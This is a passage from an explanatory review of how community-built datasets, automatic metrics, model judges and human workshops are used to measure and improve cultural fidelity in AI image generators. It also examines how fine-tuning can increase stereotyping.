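The filter also has a bias that the relevance rate doesn't show. It scores each image by its average similarity to roughly 1,700 reference images, so a close match to just one hardly changes the score. If an image's similarity to one reference rises from 0.5 to 1, its average rises by only 0.0003. The filter therefore favours pictures with the general look of the reference set and could easily miss an unusual drum or boat. According to the paper, neither of the two datasets behind the reference set covers Myanmar,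 Brunei or Timor-Leste. The researchers don't break the crawled images down by country, so it's hard to tell how many came from these three.

Volunteers covered all three countries, but very unevenly, with 3,242 accepted images relevant to Indonesia, 586 to Myanmar and only 12 to Timor-Leste. Singapore, with six million people, had 1,542, while Vietnam, with a hundred million, had 541. The organisers had tried to prevent this by offering double points towards co-authorship of the paper for images from some countries, but that can't do much where they know few people. An image from Indonesia or Singapore earned two points, one from Laos or Timor-Leste earned four, and a contributor needed 200 to become an author.

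In both routes, the researchers decided what counted as relevant. Under their guidelines, pad thai, batik and the Petronas Towers qualify, while checkers should reject ordinary chairs and homes that could be anywhere. That makes sense for a collection of cultural images, but much of life in Jakarta or Manila involves ordinary things like these, and a model fine-tuned only on distinctive things may put those distinctive things everywhere.

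The checkers didn't have to come from the country shown in the picture. Their instructions were to look up unfamiliar things on Google or Wikipedia, which are least helpful for things the web covers poorly.

The result for generated images is the most likely to be out of date, because the researchers tested only open models, and Malakouti and Ghadiyaram later improved a model by training it on images generated by commercial models. The researchers' advice against generated images still seems right for rare objects.

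### What local people knew about food

World Wide Dishes gave contributors more influence. *The World Wide Recipe* (Magomere, Ishida and colleagues, 2024) describes the dataset, which covers 765 dishes from 106 countries, with names in 131 languages. Volunteers filled in an online form about food from their own lives. The organisers chose the subject and drafted the form, but they added questions that community members suggested, so the dataset includes details such as the utensils and the time of day people eat a dish.

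The researchers compared the 765 dishes with World Cuisines, a larger dataset built from Wikipedia and its sister sites, and found no match for 462. Software compared the names, so some of these dishes may appear there under another spelling, but the examples suggest that many are missing. Contributors from Nigeria described adalu, úkwà and akìdì, three different kinds of pottage. World Cuisines has ten entries for Italian stuffed pasta but only one for pottage, which is assigned to several countries and illustrated with a potato and truffle dish.

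A model trained on the web version could learn that "Nigerian pottage" means potatoes with truffle. More web images wouldn't necessarily fix this, because the mistake is in the list of things to search for.

Some of the knowledge wasn't online. In *The Human Labour of Data Work*, a companion paper about how the team built the dataset, Hall, Dalal and colleagues (2025) report that contributors phoned their mothers, grandmothers and sisters to ask how to make dishes they had grown up eating. One organiser noticed that the Hausa, one of Nigeria's largest ethnic groups, were under-represented, and asked a Hausa acquaintance to pass the form on. An outsider looking only at country totals would have missed this gap, because Nigeria's total was the highest.

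Still, some countries' entries came from very few people. Four contributors supplied 85 Algerian dishes, and one person supplied all 33 from the Philippines.

The dataset is also much stronger on text than on pictures. It has 372 images, fewer than one for every two dishes, and only 71 are contributors' own uploads. The other 301 came from the web under open licences. Magomere and colleagues used the dish names to test DALL·E 2, DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.1, all now old. Reviewers from each country judged that DALL·E 3 drew the right food 83% of the time for the United States, 54% for South Africa and 15% for Cameroon. They also noticed that the models repeatedly showed African food in rough clay bowls.

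### The work behind 765 dishes

Twelve organisers and more than 170 other people worked on World Wide Dishes. None of the contributors was paid, because the project had no funds for it. Hall and colleagues describe the work in detail but don't count the hours. Much of the work would be easy to leave out of a budget.

"Community ambassadors" did much of the work, recruiting contributors from their own countries and helping them take part. Posts on social media brought in few dishes, so the ambassadors wrote to people one by one. They ran WhatsApp groups from their personal phones and held office hours where people completed entries together. When contributors in the Democratic Republic of the Congo couldn't reach the website, an ambassador filled in the form for them. The university's consent form was too hard to understand even in translation, partly because of terms such as "cookies", so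 the team wrote a shorter one.

Copyright caused the most frustrating work. Many contributors uploaded pictures from the web without knowing that the project couldn't use them. Ambassadors repeatedly explained the rules, but the organisers still had to delete every image whose licence they couldn't confirm. The project was meant to fill gaps in web data, yet its strict copyright rules made it discard pictures that a crawler would have taken.

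Some ambassadors also felt uneasy about asking friends and family to work for free. Most contributions came from Africa, and the team wondered whether people had volunteered because they would otherwise be left out of AI systems. The organisers would have preferred to pay everyone.

### Letting communities name the themes

Community Libraries, a project led by Microsoft's research division, went furthest in letting people set the categories. The communities in the original study are disability groups, not national or ethnic ones. *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation* (Thieme, Marques and colleagues, 2026) describes work with three organisations: one for people with vision impairments in Kenya, one for people of short stature in Kenya and one for people with dwarfism in the United States. Each signed a contract that included payment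 and agreed to produce a library of 400 photographs. One person from each organisation led the work, three days a week for three months.

Early trials had shown that people asked to define good representation gave abstract answers such as "independence". The researchers therefore began with pictures:

1. Each leader picked about ten photographs and explained why each was a good picture of the community.
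2. They arranged the main themes as a magazine, with a cover and about five feature pages.
3. They took these themes to their members, who could change them.
4. They collected 400 photographs, ideally about 20 for each of four sub-themes in five themes.
5. For each photograph, they wrote why it belonged there and drew labelled boxes around up to five important people, animals or objects. OpenAI's GPT-4o turned the photograph and the explanation into a prompt.

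The themes differed in ways a researcher would have had trouble predicting, and even the two short-stature groups needed different libraries. Both Kenyan organisations gave education a central place, while the American one emphasised family, friendship and celebration. All three chose work, but the Kenyan short-stature group wanted to show leaders and professionals alongside bartenders and tea pickers, while the American group wanted people doing everyday jobs.

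Collecting the photographs also changed the themes. Members of the Kenyan vision group who lived in the city had worried that rural pictures would reinforce stereotypes. Then their leader travelled to the countryside and met many blind farmers. "We assumed visually impaired people didn't farm," he told the researchers, and he added farming as a sub-theme. A fixed list of categories would have kept this mistake, even though the person who made it represented the community.

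The communities didn't have complete freedom. The researchers wanted themes of similar size so that no subject would dominate a model trained on the library, and they acknowledge that this structure influenced the results. But they didn't enforce it strictly. The American group used three themes, and the Kenyan vision group found only seven photographs for the digital economy.

The project also asked only for good pictures, and members of a community don't always agree on what makes a picture good. The American leader said she would feel validated if some generated images still showed strangers staring at someone with dwarfism, because it happens. A library of approved photographs might make a model's pictures more respectful but, in some ways, less true to life.

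### Does the method carry over to national cultures?

A disability organisation has members, leaders and some way of settling disagreements. The American group has more than 7,500 members and the Kenyan short-stature group about 600. Kenyan culture has no defined membership, so it's much less clear whom a project should ask, let alone who has the authority to answer.

Size is another difficulty. The short-stature group wanted to reflect Kenya's 42 tribes, and 400 photographs would allow fewer than ten for each, even if the library showed nothing else. A national library would also need pictures of food, buildings, ceremonies and landscapes, so it would soon have too few per category, as CCUB does.

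The method would probably work better for smaller cultural groups that already organise themselves, such as ulos weavers or Kerala's snake boat racing clubs. They could decide which motifs or parts of a boat matter, and 400 photographs would cover much of such a narrow subject. A national dataset could then combine many such libraries, although someone would still have to decide which groups to include.

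As far as the published accounts show, newer libraries haven't tested this yet. Microsoft's *A new approach to AI data puts communities in charge* mentions a library for Black people with albinism. Branding in Asia's *Community-Built Image Libraries to Improve AI Representation* describes another, from an international group of people who use prosthetic limbs made by Ottobock. The Ottobock case suggests that a group can build a library without an existing membership organisation, though its members then have a company in common rather than a way to make decisions together.

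### Cost, consent and errors

None of these projects reports a cost per usable image, but the time they took can be roughly compared. Each Community Library took its leader three days a week for three months, or about 39 days. Assuming eight-hour days, that is about 312 hours, or 47 minutes per photograph. This includes training sessions, meetings and rating about 300 generated images, but not the members' or researchers' time. CRAFT's writers needed under five minutes per caption.

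If SEA-VL's volunteers took five minutes to prepare a photograph with its two captions and one minute for each check, the 10,000 submissions and about 21,000 checks of the accepted images took roughly nine minutes per accepted photograph. The crawler needed a tiny fraction of a second of human time per image, partly because other people had already built the reference sets by hand.

Crawling takes by far the least work when people often photograph a subject and put the pictures online, but it can't find pictures that aren't online. The leader of the Kenyan vision group searched the web for a good picture of his community and kept finding a white man with sunglasses, a cane and a guide dog. For subjects like this, each photograph may require 47 minutes of work.

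Crawling saves time partly because nobody is asked for permission. SEA-VL's volunteers, by contrast, agreed to share their photographs and had to blur all faces except those of public figures. Blurring protects the people pictured, but a generator trained on these photographs may learn to draw blurred faces, so they are more useful for teaching it to depict food and buildings than weddings.

Community Libraries show faces, so getting consent took more work. The Kenyan vision group decided to leave out photographs with strangers in them and to ask permission from friends and relatives. It got pictures of children through schools and guardians, while adults in the American group donated photographs from their own childhoods. According to Microsoft, each community owns its library and can remove a person's pictures later. *Terms of Care* (Choksi, Huda and colleagues, 2026) describes how the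 three organisations also wrote their own licences.

Removing a photograph from a library doesn't remove it from a model already trained on it. Members asked whether their faces might be recognisable in generated images. The worry is reasonable with a dataset this small, because models fine-tuned on a few hundred images can copy them. LoRA would help a little, because a developer could delete the small file of added matrices and train a new one without that person's photographs, but the developer couldn't recall copies that other people had downloaded.

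The routes also tend to go wrong in different ways. Crawled datasets include irrelevant pictures and machine-written captions. Volunteers know what they photographed, but one keen contributor's photos can determine how a dataset shows a country's food. In a Community Library, the people at the meeting may leave out those who weren't there. The Kenyan vision group's workshop had 16 participants, all from Nairobi, and its leader discovered the farmers only because he looked for rural members afterwards.

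### Which datasets have trained an image generator?

Of the datasets that rely on community contributors, CCUB is the only one that researchers have used to fine-tune a generator in a published test. So far, they have used the others to evaluate generators.

| Dataset | Who set the categories | Use with image generators |
|---|---|---|
| CCUB | Researchers | Fine-tuned Stable Diffusion |
| SEA-VL | Researchers | Provided real images to compare with generated ones |
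| World Wide Dishes | Researchers, with changes from contributors | Provided dish names for testing three generators |
| Community Libraries | Three organisations, within the researchers' structure | Provided prompts for testing three generators and training model judges |

CRAFT and Fanar also trained generators, but staff and software assembled those datasets.

Thieme and colleagues leave it to future work to show how the libraries could improve an image generator. The libraries' most advanced use so far is in *Community Scorers*, models that learn from each leader's ratings to judge images and can filter out bad ones, as *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes. Microsoft has also trained its image models to show disability more authentically, with help from disabled people and other experts, according to Disability Scoop's *Microsoft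 Tweaking AI Depictions Of People With Autism, Other Conditions* (2025). The Disability Scoop report doesn't connect that work with the libraries.

The libraries already hold most of what a developer would need to train a generator. Each photograph has a prompt, written by GPT-4o, that describes the picture and could serve as its caption. Someone would have to check that these prompts name the important objects correctly. The labelled boxes would help with that, although they sometimes miss details, such as whether a white cane is folded. The leaders' explanations wouldn't work as captions because they are about why a photograph matters. The one for a picture of a blind shopkeeper, for example, mentions "independence, creativity and entrepreneurship".

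The experiment would take little computing, since SCoFT needed only a few hours of training on one chip. A team could fine-tune the same base model once on 400 photographs collected by a community and once on 400 that researchers had chosen from the web, with equally good captions for both. Community members who hadn't helped build the collection could compare the results without knowing which was which. If they couldn't tell the difference, letting communities choose the images might still be fairer, but it would be hard to argue that it produces better pictures.

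## How is cultural fidelity measured?

Getting community members to compare images can take weeks, but a team fine-tuning a model may want to test a new version every few hours. Most teams therefore use automatic scores during training and ask people only at the end, if at all. These scores often differ from people's judgments of cultural accuracy.

### What CLIPScore and kernel inception distance compare

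CLIPScore measures how well an image matches its prompt. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on 400 million images and captions from the web. One network turns an image into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and the other does the same with text. Training moved the vectors of matching images and captions closer together and pushed the others apart. The score depends on the angle between the two vectors:

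CLIPScore = 2.5 × cosine of the angle between image and prompt

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they're at right angles. The formula multiplies the cosine by 2.5 because even good matches rarely get above 0.4. A cosine of 0.325 gives a score of about 0.81.

CLIP was trained on the same kind of web captions as the image models, so it has little basis for scoring a snake boat above an ordinary boat when the prompt is "Chundan Vallam".

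Kernel inception distance (KID) ignores the prompt and compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. A network called Inception, which learned to sort photographs into everyday categories, turns each image into a list of visual features. A formula called a kernel, written k, then measures how similar two images' features are:

KID = average k(real, real) + average k(generated, generated) − 2 × average k(real, generated)

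If the generated images look like more of the same collection, the three averages are nearly equal and KID is close to 0. For example, averages of 1.30, 1.34 and 1.31 give a KID of 1.30 + 1.34 − (2 × 1.31) = 0.02. SCoFT multiplies KID by 1,000, which would make this 20.

The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) score depends on which real photographs the generated images are compared with. An accurate picture of a Korean market could worsen the score if those photographs include no markets. The image features used to calculate KID may also barely change when a boat's stern is the wrong shape, even if they are good enough to distinguish a boat from a bus.

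### A lower score for better pictures

SCoFT improved both KID on the cultural images and the rankings from survey participants, but CLIPScore fell from 0.813 for the base model to 0.799 for the full method.

Liu and colleagues think CLIP is at fault because it shares the base model's biases. This is plausible, since Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses CLIP's text network as its own text encoder. If CLIP links "traditional clothing, in Korea" to pictures of kimonos, it will score the base model's kimono higher than a correct hanbok.

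The other possibility is that the fine-tuned model followed its prompts slightly less closely. This would be expected, because SCoFT's memorisation penalty reduces the influence of caption details. In the separate test of that penalty, CLIPScore on new prompts fell by 0.010, nearly as much as the 0.014 drop in the main result. Participants ranked the full method best at matching the description, but they answered all four survey questions so similarly that this may only show which pictures they liked.

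Both explanations could be partly right, and the drop is under 2%. Running CLIPScore on the real photographs and their captions would be a useful check. If a photograph of a hanbok scored lower than the base model's image of a kimono, the problem would clearly be with CLIPScore.

CLIPScore can also stay almost the same when people see an improvement. When Shi and colleagues adjusted the cultural neurons in their models, people rated the images as more faithful to the culture, but CLIPScore hardly changed. Their prompts named only an object, such as "a building", so a picture of any building would match.

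### What prompts leave unsaid

*CulturalFrames* (Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) separates what a prompt states from what people who know the culture would expect anyway. If a prompt asks for a bride and groom exchanging vows at a Hindu wedding, the couple is a stated expectation, while the sacred fire and the priest are unstated ones.

The study covers ten countries and five areas of life: family, greetings, etiquette, religion and important dates. GPT-4o wrote prompts from the Cultural Atlas, an educational guide to customs, and the researchers kept the 983 that at least two of three people from the relevant country approved. The image models GPT-Image, Imagen 3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev generated 3,637 images from these prompts. Three people from the relevant country rated how well each image met both kinds of expectation, giving it 0, 0.5 or 1.

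Raters gave less than full marks 44% of the time. Of those ratings, 68% (about 30% of all ratings) involved stated expectations and 49% (about 22% of all ratings) involved unstated ones, with some involving both. GPT-Image had the highest average score, 0.85, and FLUX had the lowest, 0.63.

Stated and unstated elements are hard to separate, however. Raters marked the words in the prompt that the image got wrong, and they often marked words like "Iranian" or "Japanese". The prompt states the country but not most of what makes a scene look Iranian. About two-thirds of raters' comments from Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil concerned stated elements, compared with about a third of those from Japan and Iran.

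Nayak and colleagues then used Spearman's rank correlation to check how well automatic metrics tracked the ratings. For matching the prompt, UnifiedReward, a model trained on human ratings of images, had the highest correlation, at 0.31. VIEScore, which uses GPT-4o to produce a score and a reason, reached 0.30. CLIPScore did consistently worse. The raters' scores correlated with one another at 0.38.

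A metric's correlation with a rater can exceed 0.38, the correlation between two raters, because each rating combines a view that raters share with some personal noise. If the noise is independent, a metric that captured the shared view perfectly would have a correlation of about √0.38, or 0.62, with a single rater, and a higher one with the average of several. The best metrics agree with a rater almost as well as another rater does, but their correlation is about half of 0.62.

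Giving VIEScore the researchers' guidelines for human raters raised its correlation only slightly, from 0.30 to 0.32. Its stated reasons overlapped only partly with the raters' complaints, scoring 2.19 out of 5 for agreement without the guidelines and 2.37 with them. Training on human ratings helped more, although those ratings weren't about culture in particular. The model underlying UnifiedReward had a correlation of only 0.17 before this training.

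Researchers still use such metrics to test remedies because they're available. Nayak and colleagues took the 20 lowest-scoring prompts for each country, had Gemini add the missing cultural details, and generated new images with FLUX. The average VIEScore rose from 7.3 to 8.4. The remedy may well work, but VIEScore agrees only loosely with human judgments, and prompts picked for their low scores tend to score higher on a second try even without a remedy.

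The automatic scorer in Rege and colleagues' CuRe benchmark uses how much a model gains from extra detail in the prompt as a proxy for human judgement. A model that can draw banku from its name should gain little when the prompt adds that it's a Ghanaian dumpling. But a model may also gain little because it can't draw the item no matter how much detail it gets, as seems to have happened with DALL·E 3 and the Ethiopian jebena.

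### Accuracy, realism and variety

In *Beyond Aesthetics*, Kannen, Ahmad and colleagues (2024) considered automatic metrics inadequate for measuring cultural fidelity because the metrics were trained on data with little cultural variety. For their benchmark, CUBE, they recruited raters in Brazil, France, India, Italy, Japan, Nigeria, Turkey and the United States. The raters judged Imagen 2 and Stable Diffusion XL images of 1,000 well-known dishes, landmarks and items of art or clothing.

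Raters scored faithfulness to the description and realism separately, each from 1 to 5. A picture can match its description and still look fake. For example, one image of sushi got 5 for faithfulness and 1 for realism, with the comment that the fish looked like "glossy plastic".

For food, Imagen 2 scored 3.4 for faithfulness in the United States and 1.9 in Brazil. Stable Diffusion XL scored 3.7 and 1.5. Both scored 4.0 for French landmarks, but only 2.4 and 1.9, respectively, for Nigerian ones.

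The realism scores are less reliable for comparing countries. Japan's scores were 2.3 or lower in every category, and Imagen 2's landmarks scored 1.7 in Japan but 3.8 in India. Japanese raters were probably just stricter, and Kannen and colleagues warn that standards of realism may differ between cultures. Ratings like these are safer for comparing two models within a country, where the same people judge both.

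CUBE also measures variety, which ratings of single images can't show. Each model made eight images from a prompt that named no country, such as one for tourist landmarks. Software matched each image to the closest entry in a list of about 300,000 cultural artefacts, which also gave its country. The researchers then calculated a Vendi score, the effective number of different countries. In its basic form, with p as each country's share of the images, this is

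Vendi score = exp(−sum of p × ln p)

A set of eight images scores 1 if they all come from one country and 8 if each comes from a different country. Six from the United States and two from India score 1.75 rather than 2 because the split is uneven. Dividing the score by eight makes the maximum 1. Imagen 2 scored 0.59 for food, equivalent to 4.7 countries in eight images, and Stable Diffusion XL scored 0.29 for art, equivalent to 2.3 countries.

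For the final diversity score, the researchers multiplied the variety figure by an automatic rating of image quality. They describe the results as far from the maximum of 1, but the quality ratings averaged only 0.21 to 0.34, so even eight images from eight different countries could hardly have scored above 0.34. The variety figures are therefore more informative on their own. These figures still depend on the software identifying each artefact correctly, and it may have trouble with the same rare things as the image models.

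### Turning workshops into a checklist

A model judge can evaluate an image on more specific criteria than whether it matches its prompt. It receives the image with written instructions, often a list of yes-or-no criteria called a rubric. Fanar's developers had Gemini score images on broad criteria such as Arab culture, so the scores depend heavily on what Gemini learned about that culture in training. A more detailed rubric would reduce this dependence.

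Johnson and colleagues built such rubrics with 27 people: ten blind or partially sighted people in the UK, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. In hour-long workshops, participants considered real and generated pictures of an object and said whether each could represent the object to the public, and why. They then listed what a picture of the object must show correctly.

The researchers separated visible features from the reasons people gave for them. They dropped features that participants disagreed about, such as red reflective tape on a guide cane, and ones that seemed less essential. This left five to ten criteria per object. For example, the cane has to be a long stick with white sections and a tip, without a crooked handle or candy-cane stripes. Most criteria concerned whether the object would work and whether people could mistake it for something else.

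GPT-4o could describe some of these objects without help. When the researchers asked it to write its own rubrics, the one for the Kasavu saree was close to the community's. But its rubric for a braille notetaker, a device for reading and writing by touch, required a display for visual feedback.

A researcher who had led the workshops then applied each community rubric to 50 generated images, and so did GPT-4o. An image passed only if it met every criterion. The last column, calculated from the pass rates, shows how often a judge that rejected every image would have agreed with the researcher.

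| Object | Researcher passed (%) | GPT-4o passed (%) | Agreement (%) | Agreement if rejecting everything (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40 | 44 | 84 | 60 |
| Braille notetaker | 8 | 20 | 82 | 92 |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 18 | 12 | 78 | 82 |
| Mridangam (drum) | 10 | 21 | 84 | 90 |
| Kasavu saree | 12 | 21 | 88 | 88 |
| Chundan Vallam (snake boat) | 0 | 17 | 83 | 100 |

GPT-4o agreed with the researcher on 78 to 88% of the images, but most of the images were wrong, so rejecting every one would also have scored well. GPT-4o clearly beat that baseline only for the guide cane. It approved too many images for five of the six objects. A developer who relied on it would believe that 17% of the snake boat images were correct when none were. For the board game, it approved too few, passing only 22% of the images that the researcher had approved.

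On individual criteria, GPT-4o agreed with the researcher 98% of the time on whether a cane was white, but only 43% of the time on the shape of the snake boat's stern and 39% on whether braille dots formed valid characters. It was also poor at judging materials, such as what a drumhead was made of (46%). Many of the criteria it got wrong were very important to participants. Some of these mistakes don't affect the pass-or-fail result, because GPT-4o can miss a bad stern and still correctly fail the image for another reason.

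Newer models may be better at judging shapes, and a team can check this by having someone label 50 images. The human labels are also imperfect. They matched the majority of participants on just over 80% of the workshop images, even though those images had shaped the rubrics.

### Community Scorers

Checklists suit objects better than scenes. The leader of the Kenyan vision group who built a Community Library wanted pictures of blind students with their hands placed correctly on a device, studying beside sighted classmates. He would rate such a picture highly even if the device wasn't quite right, but the picture would fail a strict checklist for the device.

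*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* uses examples instead of the checklist. The researchers took 100 prompts from each of the three disability groups' libraries and generated three images per prompt, one each with Imagen 4 Ultra, GPT-Image-1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. One designated leader from each group rated that group's 300 images from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good).

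Using a single rater was deliberate. By then the leaders had spent months working out with their members what good pictures looked like, and the Kenyan vision group's leader had consulted more than 50 people. The leaders gave one overall rating because they found it hard to separate representation from image quality. They also found it hard to choose between two bad images, such as one that made a disabled adult look like a child and one that left out the disability.

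The researchers used LoRA to train a separate copy of Phi-4, a small Microsoft model that reads images and text, on each leader's ratings. They tested the copies on 90 to 120 new images per group, made from prompts they wrote themselves, such as "A blind person cooking". The same leaders also rated these images.

Kendall's tau measures how closely two sets of scores agree on the order of images. It is the share of image pairs that the two sets rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders, so it runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. The table shows each metric's tau with the leader's ratings. HPSv2 was trained on people's preferences between images. LLaVAScore and VQ² use models that take images as input to check the match with the prompt, and CAIRE looks up references to judge cultural relevance.

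| Metric | Vision impairment, Kenya | Short stature, Kenya | Dwarfism, United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| HPSv2 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| LLaVAScore | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| VQ² | 0.00 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| CAIRE | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Phi-4 without the ratings | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Community Scorer | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

If ties are ignored, a tau of 0.50 means the scorer ordered 75% of pairs as the leader did, and 0.22 means 61%. The Community Scorers clearly did better than Phi-4 did without the ratings, so even 300 ratings helped. Their lead over LLaVAScore wasn't statistically significant for any group after correction for multiple tests, perhaps because the test sets were small.

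The researchers also report quadratic weighted kappa, which compares the ratings themselves and weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so confusing a 1 with a 5 counts 16 times as much as confusing a 1 with a 2. In the table's order, the scorers reached 0.24, 0.46 and 0.44, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. When the Kenyan vision group's leader rated some images again six months later, his kappa with his own earlier ratings was 0.54. The second time, he sometimes noticed a mistake he had missed before, such as a blindfold on a blind person.

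The scorers generally improved with more ratings until they levelled off at around 300. One group supplied fewer than 300 ratings, and its scorer was unreliable. The paper doesn't name the group, so it's unclear which column this affects.

The researchers also tried using the scorers as filters, keeping only images with a predicted rating of 4 or 5. Without the ratings, Phi-4 let through 95 to 100% of the images that leaders had rated 1 or 2. The Community Scorers let through 20 to 50% of those images and kept 69 to 90% of the good ones. This would be useful for cleaning up a training set, but Phi-4 was a weak baseline because it kept almost everything. LLaVAScore with a well-chosen cut-off would have been a stronger one.

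All these tests measure how well a scorer agrees with the leader whose ratings trained it, so they can't show whether other members would agree. The researchers also removed most of the seriously offensive images before the leaders saw them, so the scorers may not recognise such images.

### The case for thick evaluation

In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) object to treating disagreement as an error to remove. They borrow the word "thick" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who pointed out that a thin description of a wink mentions only a closing eye, while a thick one explains what the wink means. They argue that most evaluations are thin, checking what is in the picture but not what it means to the people it shows.

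The researchers worked with 37 people in Pakistan, Sri Lanka and India, who wrote prompts about their own lives, judged the resulting images alone and then discussed them in four-hour workshops. Their comments fell into five groups:

- Incorrectness: Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower has the wrong shape.
- Missingness: pictures of Sri Lanka, an island, never show a beach.
- Specificity: a sari comes from a different region.
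- Coherence: people go boating at a Sikh temple, where nobody does that.
- Connotation: every Pakistani man has a beard, which repeats a Western idea of Pakistan.

A checklist can catch the mistake in the tower. The mistake in the boating scene is harder to catch, because every object could be drawn correctly, and someone would have to think of the rule to put on the checklist before seeing the mistake. Participants were often sure that something was wrong but struggled to explain what, saying things like "there's a vibe".

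Some disagreements came from differences in what people knew, and talking settles those. For example, participants from different parts of Pakistan discovered that they celebrated the holiday of Nauroz differently or hadn't heard of it. Other disagreements were about what a picture should show. One participant thought images of Pakistani women should reflect how most women dress, while another wanted at least one in four to look modern. A third said ambassadors would want clean streets, but "we want to have stray cats" and electricity poles.

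An average score hides disagreement among raters. If five people give an image 5 and five give it 1, it scores 3, the same as an image that all ten find mediocre. Developers should fix the mediocre image, but the divisive one may need to be part of a varied set. Qadri and colleagues therefore want results to include the context and the disagreement. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that dropping contested features from their own rubrics can favour the dominant view within a community.

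Developers can argue that they need a score cheap enough to run thousands of times. Comparing 60 versions of a model on 1,000 prompts each, with three raters per image and one minute per rating, would take 3,000 hours. At the $10 to $15 an hour that Nayak and colleagues paid, this would cost $30,000 to $45,000 for one country. That figure doesn't include any time for discussion, and four-hour workshops would be too expensive at this scale.

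Qadri and colleagues accept that thick evaluation doesn't scale well and want it to complement thin evaluation, not replace it. The two can be combined if workshop participants decide what to measure, developers use an automatic score to compare versions during training, and people from the culture judge the last few candidates. A team that collects several ratings per image can also preserve some of the disagreement, without collecting more data, by publishing the ratings' spread as well as their average. To save effort, Johnson and colleagues suggest first showing community members a rubric written by a language model, and holding full workshops only if those members find serious mistakes in it.

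A judge that scores every version of a model too high by the same amount will still rank the versions correctly. But fine-tuning is supposed to fix the details that judges have trouble detecting, so a team could train a model to draw the snake boat's stern correctly and see no improvement in GPT-4o's score.

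## Does cultural fine-tuning reduce stereotyping?

Stereotyping usually shows up only across many images, so a judge that looks at one image at a time could miss it, even if it spots every wrongly drawn boat stern. A model can therefore get better at drawing each image while the set as a whole becomes less representative of real life.

In an invented example, 30% of people in a city wear traditional dress on an ordinary day. When asked for images of people in the city, a base model shows traditional dress in 60% of them and often gets the dress wrong. After fine-tuning, the model shows traditional dress in 95% of images and always gets it right.

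| | Share wearing traditional dress | Is the dress correct? | Distance from the real share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city | 30% | Yes | 0 points |
| Base model | 60% | Often not | 30 points |
| Tuned model | 95% | Always | 65 points |

Fine-tuning has increased both the model's cultural fidelity and its stereotyping. Anyone rating images one at a time would prefer the tuned model, and it is the right choice for someone who asks for traditional dress. But taken together, its images of "people waiting for a bus" are less accurate than the base model's.

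Fine-tuning can easily cause stereotyping, because a diffusion model learns which images tend to go with a caption. If 95 of every 100 training photographs captioned "people in the city" show traditional dress, the model will tend to draw it about that often, regardless of what people there actually wear. Curators make this imbalance likely when they keep only images with a visible sign of the culture, as Vasilev and colleagues did for CRAFT. If captions name the dress whenever it appears, and enough photographs without it have plain captions, the model can link the dress to its own name instead of the city's.

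### Thobes in Fanar 2.0

Abbas and colleagues count it as a success that Fanar 2.0 "more reliably depicts men wearing traditional garments" when a prompt involves people in Arab settings. These garments include the thobe, a long, usually white robe that many men in the Gulf wear with a headscarf called a ghutra. The change could make the images more accurate or introduce a new stereotype.

They wanted the model to follow local preferences when a prompt doesn't specify clothing, and they thought general models drew culturally expected clothing too rarely. But they give no figures for what people wear, so "too rarely" here means less often than users expect. Users' expectations may be quite different from what people wear.

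The right share of images showing thobes also depends on the prompt. Two Qatari men in a majlis, a room for receiving guests, might well wear thobes in nearly every image. But "a man in Doha" calls for a wider range of clothes, because most people who live in Qatar are foreigners. "Arab settings" also include Beirut and Tunis, where few men wear a thobe. One of Fanar's published sample prompts, "Man drinking tea from a small glass", doesn't specify a place or nationality.

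The labels on the training images may blur these differences. In an example from Abbas and colleagues, a model labeled a photograph of an awards ceremony at a cycling race in Qatar. It listed the thobe and ghutra as both "eastern" and "islamic", and professional cycling as "western". If captions follow labels like these, the image model may learn to connect Islam in general with the dress of one region.

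Fanar's benchmark couldn't detect a new cliché because it uses one image per prompt and none of its 12 criteria measures variety. A model that put every man in a thobe would lose no points as long as a thobe was plausible in each scene.

To find out, the team would need to know how often men wear thobes in particular places and situations. Counts at ordinary places and times would be a better guide than photographs from the web, because people photograph weddings and official events more than trips to the supermarket. The team would then use both Fanar and its base model to generate many images from prompts that don't mention clothes, and count the thobes. If the true share were 30%, the share in a sample of 100 images would usually be within about nine percentage points of that, so even 100 images would be enough to distinguish 30% from 60%.

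Fanar's prompt rewriter would have to be turned off, since rewriting can also add markers. For example, the rewriter that Urman and colleagues tested added marigolds, the Taj Mahal and rangoli (patterns made on the ground) to Indian scenes. A prompt for a Qatari man in jeans would also be useful. If he still appeared in a thobe, the model would have learned a stereotype strong enough to override the prompt.

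### Why recognisable images score well

A score based on whether a judge can name the country gives models a reason to use obvious markers. Suppose a judge can place the invented city in 90% of images with traditional dress and in 30% of images without it:

score = 0.9 × share with the dress + 0.3 × share without it

A set of images with the same mix of clothes as the city would score 48%, the tuned model 87%, and a model that put everyone in traditional dress 90%. The accurate set would score lowest because many real scenes could be in several countries.

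CultureBench, whose judges try to name each image's region, uses a score of this kind. When Shi and colleagues amplified the cultural neurons more strongly, the images moved closer to "the prototypical features of the target culture", and the score rose until it peaked. A model could improve its score by depicting the culture more accurately, exaggerating it, or both.

The researchers define cultural consistency so that the cues in an image must suit the context and be "roughly consistent with real-world cultural statistics". Experts also removed images and captions that they considered stereotypical. But these safeguards against stereotyping apply to the definition and the dataset, not to the score. The score measures only whether the judge picked the right region. It doesn't compare how often a cue appears with how common it is in real life. Shi and colleagues say their method preserves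 diversity, but they don't report a measure of it.

Automatic scores for how well an image matches its prompt have a related problem. Malakouti and colleagues found that these scores tended to rise with exaggeration, whereas people's ratings didn't. They therefore measured exaggeration separately. A language model lists possible stereotypes for a country, and software scores how strongly each one appears in an image and in real photographs:

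excess = score in the generated image − average score in real photographs

For each image, they take the largest excess, or 0 if none is positive, and average the results.

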